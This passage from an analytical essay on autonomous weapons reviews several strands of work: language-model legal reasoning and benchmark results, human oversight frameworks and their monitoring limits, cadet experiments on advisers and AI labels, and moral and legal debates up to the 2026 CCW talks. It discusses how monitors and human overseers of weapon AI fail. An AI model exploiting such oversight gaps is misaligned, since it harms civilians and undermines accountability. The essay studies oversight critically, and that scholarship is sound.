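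This exchange of coverage for accuracy is attractive for a weapon, which can hold fire when it gets no answer. The figures are probably optimistic for a battlefield, though, because the tax cases were short written descriptions with all the relevant facts, and nobody was trying to deceive the translator.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the numbers in the cases and rules to see whether models had memorised the published test. They found that plain language models were less stable under these changes than hybrids. Other evidence supports leaving more of the reasoning to the model. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models that reasoned in a formal structure themselves were more accurate on legal questions than those that passed a translation to a solver. But this approach may be less faithful, meaning that a model's answer can differ from what the solver would derive. An investigator would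 then have a formal-looking argument that didn't support the decision.

### From a planning room to a small aircraft

The simulations by Drinkall and by Li and colleagues tested planning, in which a model reads a description and recommends what armed forces should do. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always apply to another. A planning model chooses among many actions, while a weapon may only have to decide whether to attack one vehicle. The weapon also has to extract its facts from sensor data instead of reading them in a description.

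Evidence from robots suggests that physical settings add further problems. According to *ARC* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, also called ASIMOV but unrelated to DARPA's programme, tested whether models respect the limits of a particular robot body. Every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025.

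The computer on board matters as well. The best models run in data centres, and an aircraft can consult one only while its radio works. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop to imitate military hardware in the field. They also compressed the models by storing their numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and time:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law of war | 31–38.5% | 7.5–14.5% |
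| Average time for a decision | 27–31 seconds | 17–20 seconds |

The compressed models met the 5-second time limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. The high compliance scores of large models are therefore little evidence of how a small model on a weapon would perform. The low scores don't transfer directly either, because the small models tested were general-purpose ones writing whole battle plans, and two of them dated from 2024. A newer model trained to give one-word answers on one narrow task could be much faster and more accurate, but it would need its own tests on the hardware it will use.

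A designer can also use the language model only before flight. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) does this for drones that need a safe landing site. OpenAI's o3 drafts rules from experts' constraints and labelled examples, and experts inspect the rules after they are tested in a simulator. In flight, the drone runs only the accepted rules, which can handle uncertain facts and record which facts led to each result. The patrol aircraft could work the same way, with lawyers reviewing the draft rules before take-off. However, it would lose the open-ended interpretation that makes plain language attractive, and it would again recognise a soldier waving a shirt to surrender only if someone had anticipated that signal when the rules were written.

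## From values to requirements for human oversight

A lawyer who approves a drone's rules before take-off still needs a way to check afterwards what the drone did. Some researchers have therefore begun to study the people and procedures around a weapon rather than the rules inside it. Many of them use value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn introduced in the early 1990s to address moral questions in the design of computer systems.

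The method has three parts, which designers repeat as they learn more. They identify the people a technology will affect and the values at stake, ask those people how they understand and rank the values, and examine which technical features support or hinder those values. The method assumes that no technology is neutral. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) gives the example of safety catches. An M16 rifle has a separate lever that the soldier must move before firing, while a Glock pistol has its safety built into the trigger. The Glock's design protects the owner and bystanders from accidental shots, but it removes the delay before firing and so may be less safe for the person in front of the gun. Designers of a drone make similar choices when they select its sensors, thresholds and even its battery, because a drone that is low on power can't wait for patients to leave a clinic.

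### From accountability to a log

Values are too abstract to build, so designers translate each value into norms and each norm into requirements that somebody can inspect. For the patrol aircraft, one such chain might be:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Accountability |
| Norm | Each attack must be traceable to a person |
| Requirement | Before releasing a weapon, the aircraft stores the names of those who activated it and approved the target, the time, the sensor images, and the certainty score and its threshold |
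| Inspection | Using only the log, investigators name the responsible people for 100 simulated strikes |

An engineer can read the chain downwards to find out what to build, and a critic can read it upwards to ask whether a log provides accountability. Verdiesen's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the Dutch army supported, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under this definition, a person is accountable to a forum, such as a court, if they have to explain their conduct to it and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose consequences.

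By that standard, the log is only a start. Verdiesen describes three gaps that could remain:

- **Technical:** nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions.
- **Socio-technical:** the information exists, but the operator lacks the skill or the motivation to interpret it.
- **Governance:** the operator could explain the strike, but no institution makes anyone do so.

The log narrows the technical gap without closing it. It would show that the software gave "launcher" a score of 0.96, but not why.

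Verdiesen's own chain also runs from accountability, through transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm, to requirements such as a screen for sensor information and a picture of the decision tree. The second requirement would not suit a neural network, which has no decision tree to display. Verdiesen uses the chain only for orientation, since each step depends on the designer's judgement and another designer could derive different requirements from accountability.

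### Asking people what they value

In an earlier study, Verdiesen and two colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians about autonomous weapons. They had compared general theories of human values with the debate on these weapons, run a short exploratory survey and interviewed experts. The nine items that emerged as most important were blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety.

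Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that some items on the list of values are only factors related to values. Anxiety, for example, is a reaction to a weapon, not a standard for judging it. A designer could reduce anxiety by making the weapon safer, but also by keeping the public badly informed.

Boshuijzen-van Burken also criticises the survey's scenario, in which a car driven by an insurgent approaches fast from behind a mountain range. This may bring back a feeling of danger for soldiers who have served abroad, while most Dutch civilians have never experienced anything like it. Differences between the two groups' answers may therefore reflect their memories as much as their values.

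For the dissertation, Verdiesen used a new scenario in which an armed drone protects soldiers clearing a road of improvised bombs and detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away from them. Two groups of participants discussed the values involved, and experts from outside the panel then reviewed the findings. The scenarios were more realistic this time, but, as Boshuijzen-van Burken notes, none of the participants were lay people.

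Boshuijzen-van Burken's 2023 article, which reports no new survey, recommends meetings with a carefully chosen range of people and an analysis of public debate, including social media. Military secrecy makes this difficult, so participants may have to discuss hypothetical weapons. The debate is also so polarised that soldiers and campaigners may be reluctant to meet each other.

These studies left out the people most at risk. Value sensitive design distinguishes people who use a technology from those who are affected by it without using it, and its founders warned that designers often ignore the second group. Verdiesen concentrated on the military, policymakers, industry and non-governmental organisations, and did not fully analyse who is affected. People who live where armed drones operate might rank values very differently from a Dutch officer, so a list compiled without them is weak evidence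 of what "society" wants from a weapon.

### Oversight from outside the machine

The Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon assumes that nobody can stop an attack once it has been launched. Verdiesen therefore argues that meaningful human control, a common demand in the treaty debate, is not enough, because engineers and soldiers usually take "control" to mean being able to cause or prevent an outcome. The dissertation's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework adds institutions that supervise the weapon and the people who use it. It is a grid of three layers and three periods. Applied to the patrol aircraft, it might look like this:

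| Layer | Before the mission | During the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The government sets the rules of engagement | An independent body monitors the mission | A court or parliament demands explanations |
| Socio-technical | Operators train, and the commander plans the mission | An operator watches the aircraft | The unit reviews each strike |
| Technical | Engineers test the software | The aircraft records its actions | Technicians examine the log |

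The cell for governance during the mission is the most likely to be empty in practice. Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, explains that often no institution monitors or authorises the weapon's behaviour in real time. The operator may also lack the information, tools or authority to step in.

Verdiesen connects the cells using the Glass Box method. In its interpretation stage, people translate values into norms and then into conditions on the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, a monitor checks the system's behaviour against those conditions. The norms are outside the machine, so the software, unlike a BOID agent or Arkin's governor, doesn't need to represent them. Even if the software is a black box, a lawyer can see which condition it violated.

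This works well for some norms. Verdiesen's drone must stay out of a restricted zone, and a monitor can verify this by comparing its flight path with a map, regardless of how the navigation software works. But "cause no excessive harm" isn't something the monitor can measure directly. Someone would have to replace it with a measurable limit, such as a maximum number of people near the target. The monitor might count them using the same camera that the weapon uses, in which case it would miss the patients whenever the camera did.

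Verdiesen simulated the method with coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move through the steps of a process. Another limitation is that the model covers only planning before a flight and evaluation after it. A monitor that works this way enforces norms but doesn't regiment them. It could identify a drone that had entered the restricted zone and keep it on the ground the next day, but it would detect a strike on the clinic only after it happened.

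### What Dutch officers and officials thought

Schipper's master's thesis from Radboud University is the main attempt to compare the framework with military practice. It is based on three policy documents and eleven interviews. The interviewees were four commanders, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose interview came from a related study.

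Schipper found that the Dutch army takes the law of war and clear lines of responsibility seriously, but that autonomous weapons expose three weaknesses. Thorough legal reviews are hard to carry out before the weapons are used, commanders might delegate targeting decisions to weapons that cannot reliably follow the law, and it becomes harder to hold anyone accountable through reviews after an attack. The framework helped locate these problems but not solve them. Glass Box helped somewhat, though much less with distinction, proportionality and necessity than with norms that are easy to observe.

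This verdict seems fair, but the evidence is limited. Schipper notes that no army has used the framework in an operation, so the study couldn't show whether the framework prevents mistakes. Schipper also used the framework's three layers to write the interview questions and sort the answers, so the finding that it is good at organising problems is partly a result of the study's design.

### A robot's advice to cadets

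Every version of the framework relies on people to notice when the machine is wrong. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), an experiment at the US Air Force Academy, tested how easily an adviser can change such people's moral judgement. For three months, 62 cadets worked in a simulated command centre, where either a humanoid robot or a human advised them and helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

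The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in a hypothetical war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (1) to sacrificing all the civilians (5). Option 5 would cause the fewest deaths overall. Each cadet chose three times: without advice, after written advice to minimise total deaths, and after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

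| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the second advice | 18 | 10 |
| Median choice: at first, after first advice, after second | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |

Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first advice, 16 eventually returned to their original answer and 14 finished with a different one. Very few said they had simply followed the adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others expressed similar doubts, yet the robot's advice changed about the same share of choices in its group as the human's advice did in the other.

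The first advice moved many cadets towards deliberately killing civilians to reduce the total number of deaths, even though this would violate the principle of distinction. That should worry anyone who relies on human oversight. The second advice moved them back, so an adviser can also strengthen respect for the law.

However, no group made the three choices without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds because they were asked again. All the cadets received the recommendations in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of the second recommendation from a return to their own views. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the advisers. Choosing among millions of hypothetical deaths is also very different from approving one strike. The researchers recommend that advisers present competing values together,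 which would at least prevent the order of the advice from deciding the outcome.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army study, tested a simpler kind of assistance. Cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. In each 20-second video, a person appeared and produced either a rifle or a camera, or, in a second series, a gun or a phone. The cadets were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. To imitate object-recognition software, each video had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. Each cadet saw 12 of the 24 videos. The first round had 54 cadets, and the second had 27 others, who saw darker, blurred versions.

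The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The cadets made the right decision 78 per cent of the time with clear videos and 69 per cent with blurred ones. What the person was holding mattered much more, as the study's statistical model shows. These are the estimated chances of a correct decision when the label was wrong, for a person in military clothing in the rifle and camera videos and for a woman in the gun and phone videos:

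| Object | Right decision | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that with clear videos, the cadets were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 69 per cent when they should have shot. These figures contradict their model, in which the cadets did much worse when they should have held fire. The figures make sense if they mean that 96 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, and 69 per cent of their shots were right. If so, almost a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone, and the cadets were too quick to shoot.

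The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects. Like the drilling truck that the patrol aircraft mistook for a rocket launcher, the camera was harmless but looked like a weapon. A human overseer is supposed to catch this kind of error, but many cadets missed it and remained confident when they were wrong.

Half of the labels in the full set of videos were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, which was sensible with such a poor system. The study therefore doesn't show that soldiers generally ignore AI. They might put much more trust in labels that are right 99 times out of 100, which would make the rare mistakes dangerous. The cadets also had time to look for themselves and only one screen to watch. An operator supervising several aircraft for hours might depend on the labels far more.

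A norm such as "a person must confirm every target" therefore needs a requirement about the person as well as the software. During exercises, for example, the army could insert harmless objects with convincing false labels and measure how many of the false labels operators catch at the end of a long shift. If operators miss most of them, their confirmation adds little protection, even when the log records their names.

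### Which values count

The main criticism of value sensitive design is that it doesn't specify which values count. Jacobs and Huldtgren argued in 2018, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken, that without an explicit ethical commitment, designers can't distinguish genuine moral values from mere preferences. A majority could then get the technology it wants even if that technology does terrible harm to a minority. For a weapon, that minority could be the people near its targets.

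Some defenders reply that the method does include moral commitments. Friedman and Hendry, for instance, treat justice as one of three objective values that belong in every project. This commitment rules out a purely majoritarian design, but people who agree on justice can still disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians.

Borning and Muller recommend that the method take no position on whether values are universal and let engineers decide which view suits their project. This addresses the complaint that the method imposes one culture's values on everyone, but it does little to answer Jacobs and Huldtgren, who object to giving designers so much freedom.

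Verdiesen adds a reply that works better for weapons. Moral values differ between cultures, but countries with very different histories have formally endorsed some of the values behind international law, including the protection of civilians. A designer can therefore treat that protection as fixed, regardless of survey results.

Umbrello and colleagues go further and call an autonomous weapon "ethical" if it follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken accepts this as a minimum but objects that technical choices, such as thresholds and sensors, also involve values. For example, the law forbids an attack on the people drilling a well for the clinic, but it gives no agreed number for how probable it must be that their truck is a launcher before the aircraft may attack. A higher threshold protects the drillers but lets more real launchers escape, so whoever sets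 it must decide how to divide the risk between the drillers and the town the launchers might hit.

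## Moral objections, legal review and treaty talks

Many critics would oppose the patrol aircraft even if it recognised launchers, clinics and surrendering soldiers at least as well as the best pilot and its coded rules matched the law of war. Some think a machine should never kill people, however accurate it is, while others worry about who would answer for its remaining mistakes.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

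One common objection is that a machine violates people's dignity when it kills them. In one version, the machine cannot understand or value the life it ends, so it treats its victim as an object. In another, lethal force is justified only if a human has reflected on it. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, thought a person should "decide afresh" each time lethal force is used.

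In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Heller replies that such critics treat the weapon too much like a person. Heller argues that it only carries out targeting rules that people programmed, so the people who chose which kinds of target it would attack made the decision to kill.

This is a good answer to the complaint that machines make moral decisions, but it doesn't fully answer Heyns. The programmers and commanders chose a category, such as enemy rocket launchers, and nobody considered the particular launcher being attacked or its crew. However, much of human warfare also fails Heyns's standard, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider each soldier in the trench. Heller accuses the critics of a romantic and outdated view of war, in which most killing happens face to face. Anyone who accepts Heyns's standard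 has to object to artillery as well, or explain why a gunner's decision about a trench differs from a commander's decision about a patrol area.

Other critics say only humans can feel compassion for their enemies. Heller answers that compassion is irrelevant to compliance with IHL, that it can lead to bad outcomes, and that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. More generally, he thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls negative emotions, when real soldiers are subject to bias, fear and physical limits.

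Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers do. Evidence that people perform badly, including Arkin's figures on soldiers' misconduct, can't establish that the weapons will do better. But it weakens any objection that relies on soldiers being wise and merciful.

### Permission to kill is not an order

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow international humanitarian law (IHL) better than humans do. Their argument depends on the fact that IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants under certain conditions but never obliges them to do so. A soldier may therefore spare someone whom the law would allow him to kill.

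Their best-known example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, partly because a man in that position was "visibly a fellow-creature". He also admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories, about five men who refused to fire at enemies they could lawfully have killed.

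Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law permits against every legitimate target. Better compliance with the law could then lead to more deaths. In an invented example, soldiers encounter 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. They kill 80, spare 20 and unlawfully kill 5 civilians. Autonomous weapons in the same position kill all 100 fighters and 2 civilians. The weapons commit fewer unlawful killings, but the total number of deaths rises from 85 to 102. Nobody seems to know how often soldiers spare lawful targets, and the 20 spared fighters might go on to kill others.

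In Arkin's governor, a permission can turn into an order. The governor allows an attack only if a coded obligation requires it, so someone has to turn what the law permits into an obligation. The aircraft must then carry out any attack that passes every check. But commanders don't have to convert every permission. They could order the aircraft to attack only launchers, even though the law permits other targets, so the number of people killed depends on their orders as well as on the machine.

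A designer could also program some mercy, for example by forbidding attacks on soldiers who are bathing. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon with such restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. But they point out that programmed mercy would still follow preset rules. For them, part of human dignity is the belief that nobody's fate is completely settled in advance, and that an enemy might hold fire out of compassion or "even due to sheer whim". They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection.

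That last point is harder to defend. If unpredictability were enough, a designer could make the aircraft spare one target in ten at random, and few people would think this restored anyone's dignity. It must matter that a person makes the choice, but personal choices can be unfair. Orwell described the running man as "similar to yourself", and a soldier who spares people who seem similar may be less merciful to those who don't.

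The argument also depends on soldiers having a real choice. IHL doesn't oblige them to attack, but their own military may legally punish them for disobeying a lawful order. A pilot several kilometres away would probably never notice the man's trousers. The argument is therefore strongest for infantry at close range and weaker for aircraft, where fewer such moments would be lost.

Autonomous weapons could also increase the total number of deaths by making wars more frequent. If machines replace soldiers, a democratic government has fewer deaths among its own troops to justify to voters. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection, and adds that weapons that spare more civilians would make going to war politically easier still. But he notes that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

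### Who answers for a mistake

Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous robot's war crime is one version of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. A court can't meaningfully punish the patrol aircraft that mistook the drilling truck for a launcher. The programmers never intended to kill well-diggers, and the commander relied on test results that looked sound. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof that the accused acted deliberately or, on some views, recklessly, so there might be nobody to convict.

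But a human pilot who honestly mistook the truck for a launcher would not be guilty of a war crime either. Heller argues that critics greatly overstate the gap and that criminal responsibility works much the same way for soldiers and autonomous weapons. The objection depends on somebody normally being held responsible for a soldier's mistake, and often nobody is.

Real carelessness may still be harder to prosecute when the aircraft is autonomous. If a pilot ignored an obvious warning, a court can examine what one person knew at one moment. With an autonomous aircraft, the carelessness may be spread among the people who labelled the training images, set the threshold, approved the tests and chose the patrol area. Each may have made an error too small to support a conviction. A log of rules, thresholds and names would help investigators find these people, but it wouldn't make any of their errors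 a crime.

There are also remedies other than criminal trials. A state can be responsible for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for harm that autonomous weapons cause. Such payments could compensate the well-diggers' families but might not satisfy people who want a particular person to answer for the deaths.

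Diplomats have mostly dealt with the problem by declaring that responsibility stays with humans. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Campaigners want more than a declaration, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if there is meaningful human control.

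### Control before the attack or during it

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Shany and Shereshevsky describe a broad reading, in which people can exercise control at any stage of the weapon's life, including when they design it or send it on a mission. They adopt a narrower reading, which requires that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target.

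The two readings give very different results:

| Weapon | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Patrol aircraft with coded rules and no radio link | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Patrol aircraft with coded rules and an operator who can stop each attack | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Patrol aircraft with such an operator but no coded rules | Satisfied | Satisfied |

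Setting rules beforehand and laying a mine both satisfy the broad reading, which therefore excludes almost nothing. On the narrow reading, coded rules are neither sufficient nor necessary. But an operator with two seconds and a blurred picture nominally satisfies the narrow reading, so a useful version would have to specify how much time and information the operator needs.

The UN expert group used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states in 2025 whether direct control during an attack was always necessary, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target.

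In September 2026, Turkey said that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to an unofficial transcript published by the United Nations. It also said that a weapon could still perform autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised beforehand. This position is close to the broad reading. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) instead called for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful control, whatever term states use for it.

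At the same September session, the chair clarified what counts as choosing a target. If officers identify a particular enemy formation, they have determined the set of targets themselves. If they enter a category, such as rocket launchers, and the weapon picks objects within it, the weapon still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon. So a commander who codes a target profile has limited what the weapon can attack but has not selected its target. This definition determines which weapons the rules would cover, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough.

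It is uncertain whether existing law requires meaningful human control. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in international humanitarian law, but think lawyers might derive one from the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no treaty rule applies. They find stronger support in human rights law, but warn that states may ignore obligations derived from such general principles. For example, key states and commentators rejected 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that forces must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets.

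### What a legal reviewer could learn

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself, with no international inspector and no duty to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

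The words "some or all circumstances" matter a great deal for the patrol aircraft. A reviewer might approve it for a closed desert and reject it for a road past a clinic. If the aircraft's rules exist as a formal specification, the reviewer can examine them directly, but many questions need other evidence:

| Question | What the specification can show | What the reviewer must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
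| Could it attack a working hospital? | Whether any combination of recorded facts permits an attack on something recorded as a hospital | How often it records a hospital as something else |
| Could it cause excessive harm? | The formula and the limit | Whether the estimates are accurate and the limit is legally defensible |
| Will it respect surrender? | Which signals count as surrender | Whether the sensors detect them, and which other signals soldiers use |
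| What has an update changed? | Which rules are new or different | Whether a retrained classifier makes different mistakes |

The specification is most useful for finding mistakes in the rules. A reviewer could check whether a mission order can override a legal prohibition, and what the aircraft does when no rule applies. Simple checks could also reveal errors like the reversed inequality in the 2023 targeting model. With a neural network alone, the reviewer would have to infer the rules from the weapon's behaviour in tests.

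A proof that the software follows its specification adds confidence only if it covers the version in the aircraft. Updates are a particular problem because engineers can retrain the perception software without changing the legal rules. The GGE on LAWS draft recommends a further check after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Comparing the old and new rules would not reveal that a retrained classifier had started to confuse drilling trucks with launchers, so the state would need to repeat its field tests.

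The campaign group Article 36 (2025) includes predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the core elements of effective rules on human control. Formal rules can help investigators trace and explain a decision. They help less with predictability, because predicting an attack also requires knowing the sensor readings in advance, and reliability depends mostly on testing.

Outsiders may never see the specification. The GGE draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, and Turkey put on record that nothing in the group's September report should require states to share source code or training data. A state could publish its coded legal rules without the rest of the software, but this could help an enemy, which might park its launchers near a clinic if it learned that the aircraft never fires within 500 metres of one.

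### Geneva, November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report was greatly weakened, but a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules.

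States then had to decide what to do next at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal shrank. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the changes of wording speak for themselves:

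| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning both had disappeared.

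The legal news service Jurist reports that the expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

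Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The CCW has 128 parties, so either description suggests broad support, but its consensus rule means a majority cannot adopt an instrument over objections.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some basis, since the experts previously had only to formulate elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself. But states have left its legal force undecided, and the mandate doesn't require it to prohibit anything. It could be a treaty with new bans or a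 voluntary document that restates existing law.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people should now pursue rules outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

### Limits on use instead of coded law

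None of the proposals in the December 2025 draft would require states to write the law of war into a weapon's software. Nor would the additions that the ICRC proposed in August 2026. The GGE on LAWS draft says that its rules must be taken into account in a weapon's design, which might encourage some coded constraints, but it leaves the method to states. It gives the assessment of legal obligations to a human and recommends limits on:

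- the types of targets
- how long the weapon operates
- the area it covers
- how many attacks it can make by itself

A commander might allow the patrol aircraft to attack only rocket launchers, within a marked area, for two hours and no more than three times. These limits are far easier to program than proportionality, because the aircraft doesn't have to compare lives with military gains. But it still needs a good classifier to recognise launchers and accurate navigation to stay in its area. Both can fail, and an enemy could interfere with them.

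Under another provision, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. This would rule out most methods that let agents create or revise their own norms while running, at least where those norms affect an attack.

The draft was provisional, and many of its measures are only things that states "should" do. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC complained that the next summer's version had dropped a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored because other objects, such as requisitioned vehicles, can regain civilian status before a strike.

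The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profiles represent people. Under such a ban, programmers would not need to code many of the hardest rules, such as those on civilians who join the fighting. They would still need to code rules on surrender, since the crew of a launcher might surrender while an autonomous aircraft was preparing to attack the vehicle.

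The restriction to military objectives by nature would allow an attack on the launcher beside the clinic. But the ICRC (2026) also wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which would rule out the attack. If states accepted that limit, software for weighing civilian harm would matter mainly when civilians entered the area unexpectedly. A simple rule to break off the attack might then be enough, provided the aircraft detected them in time.
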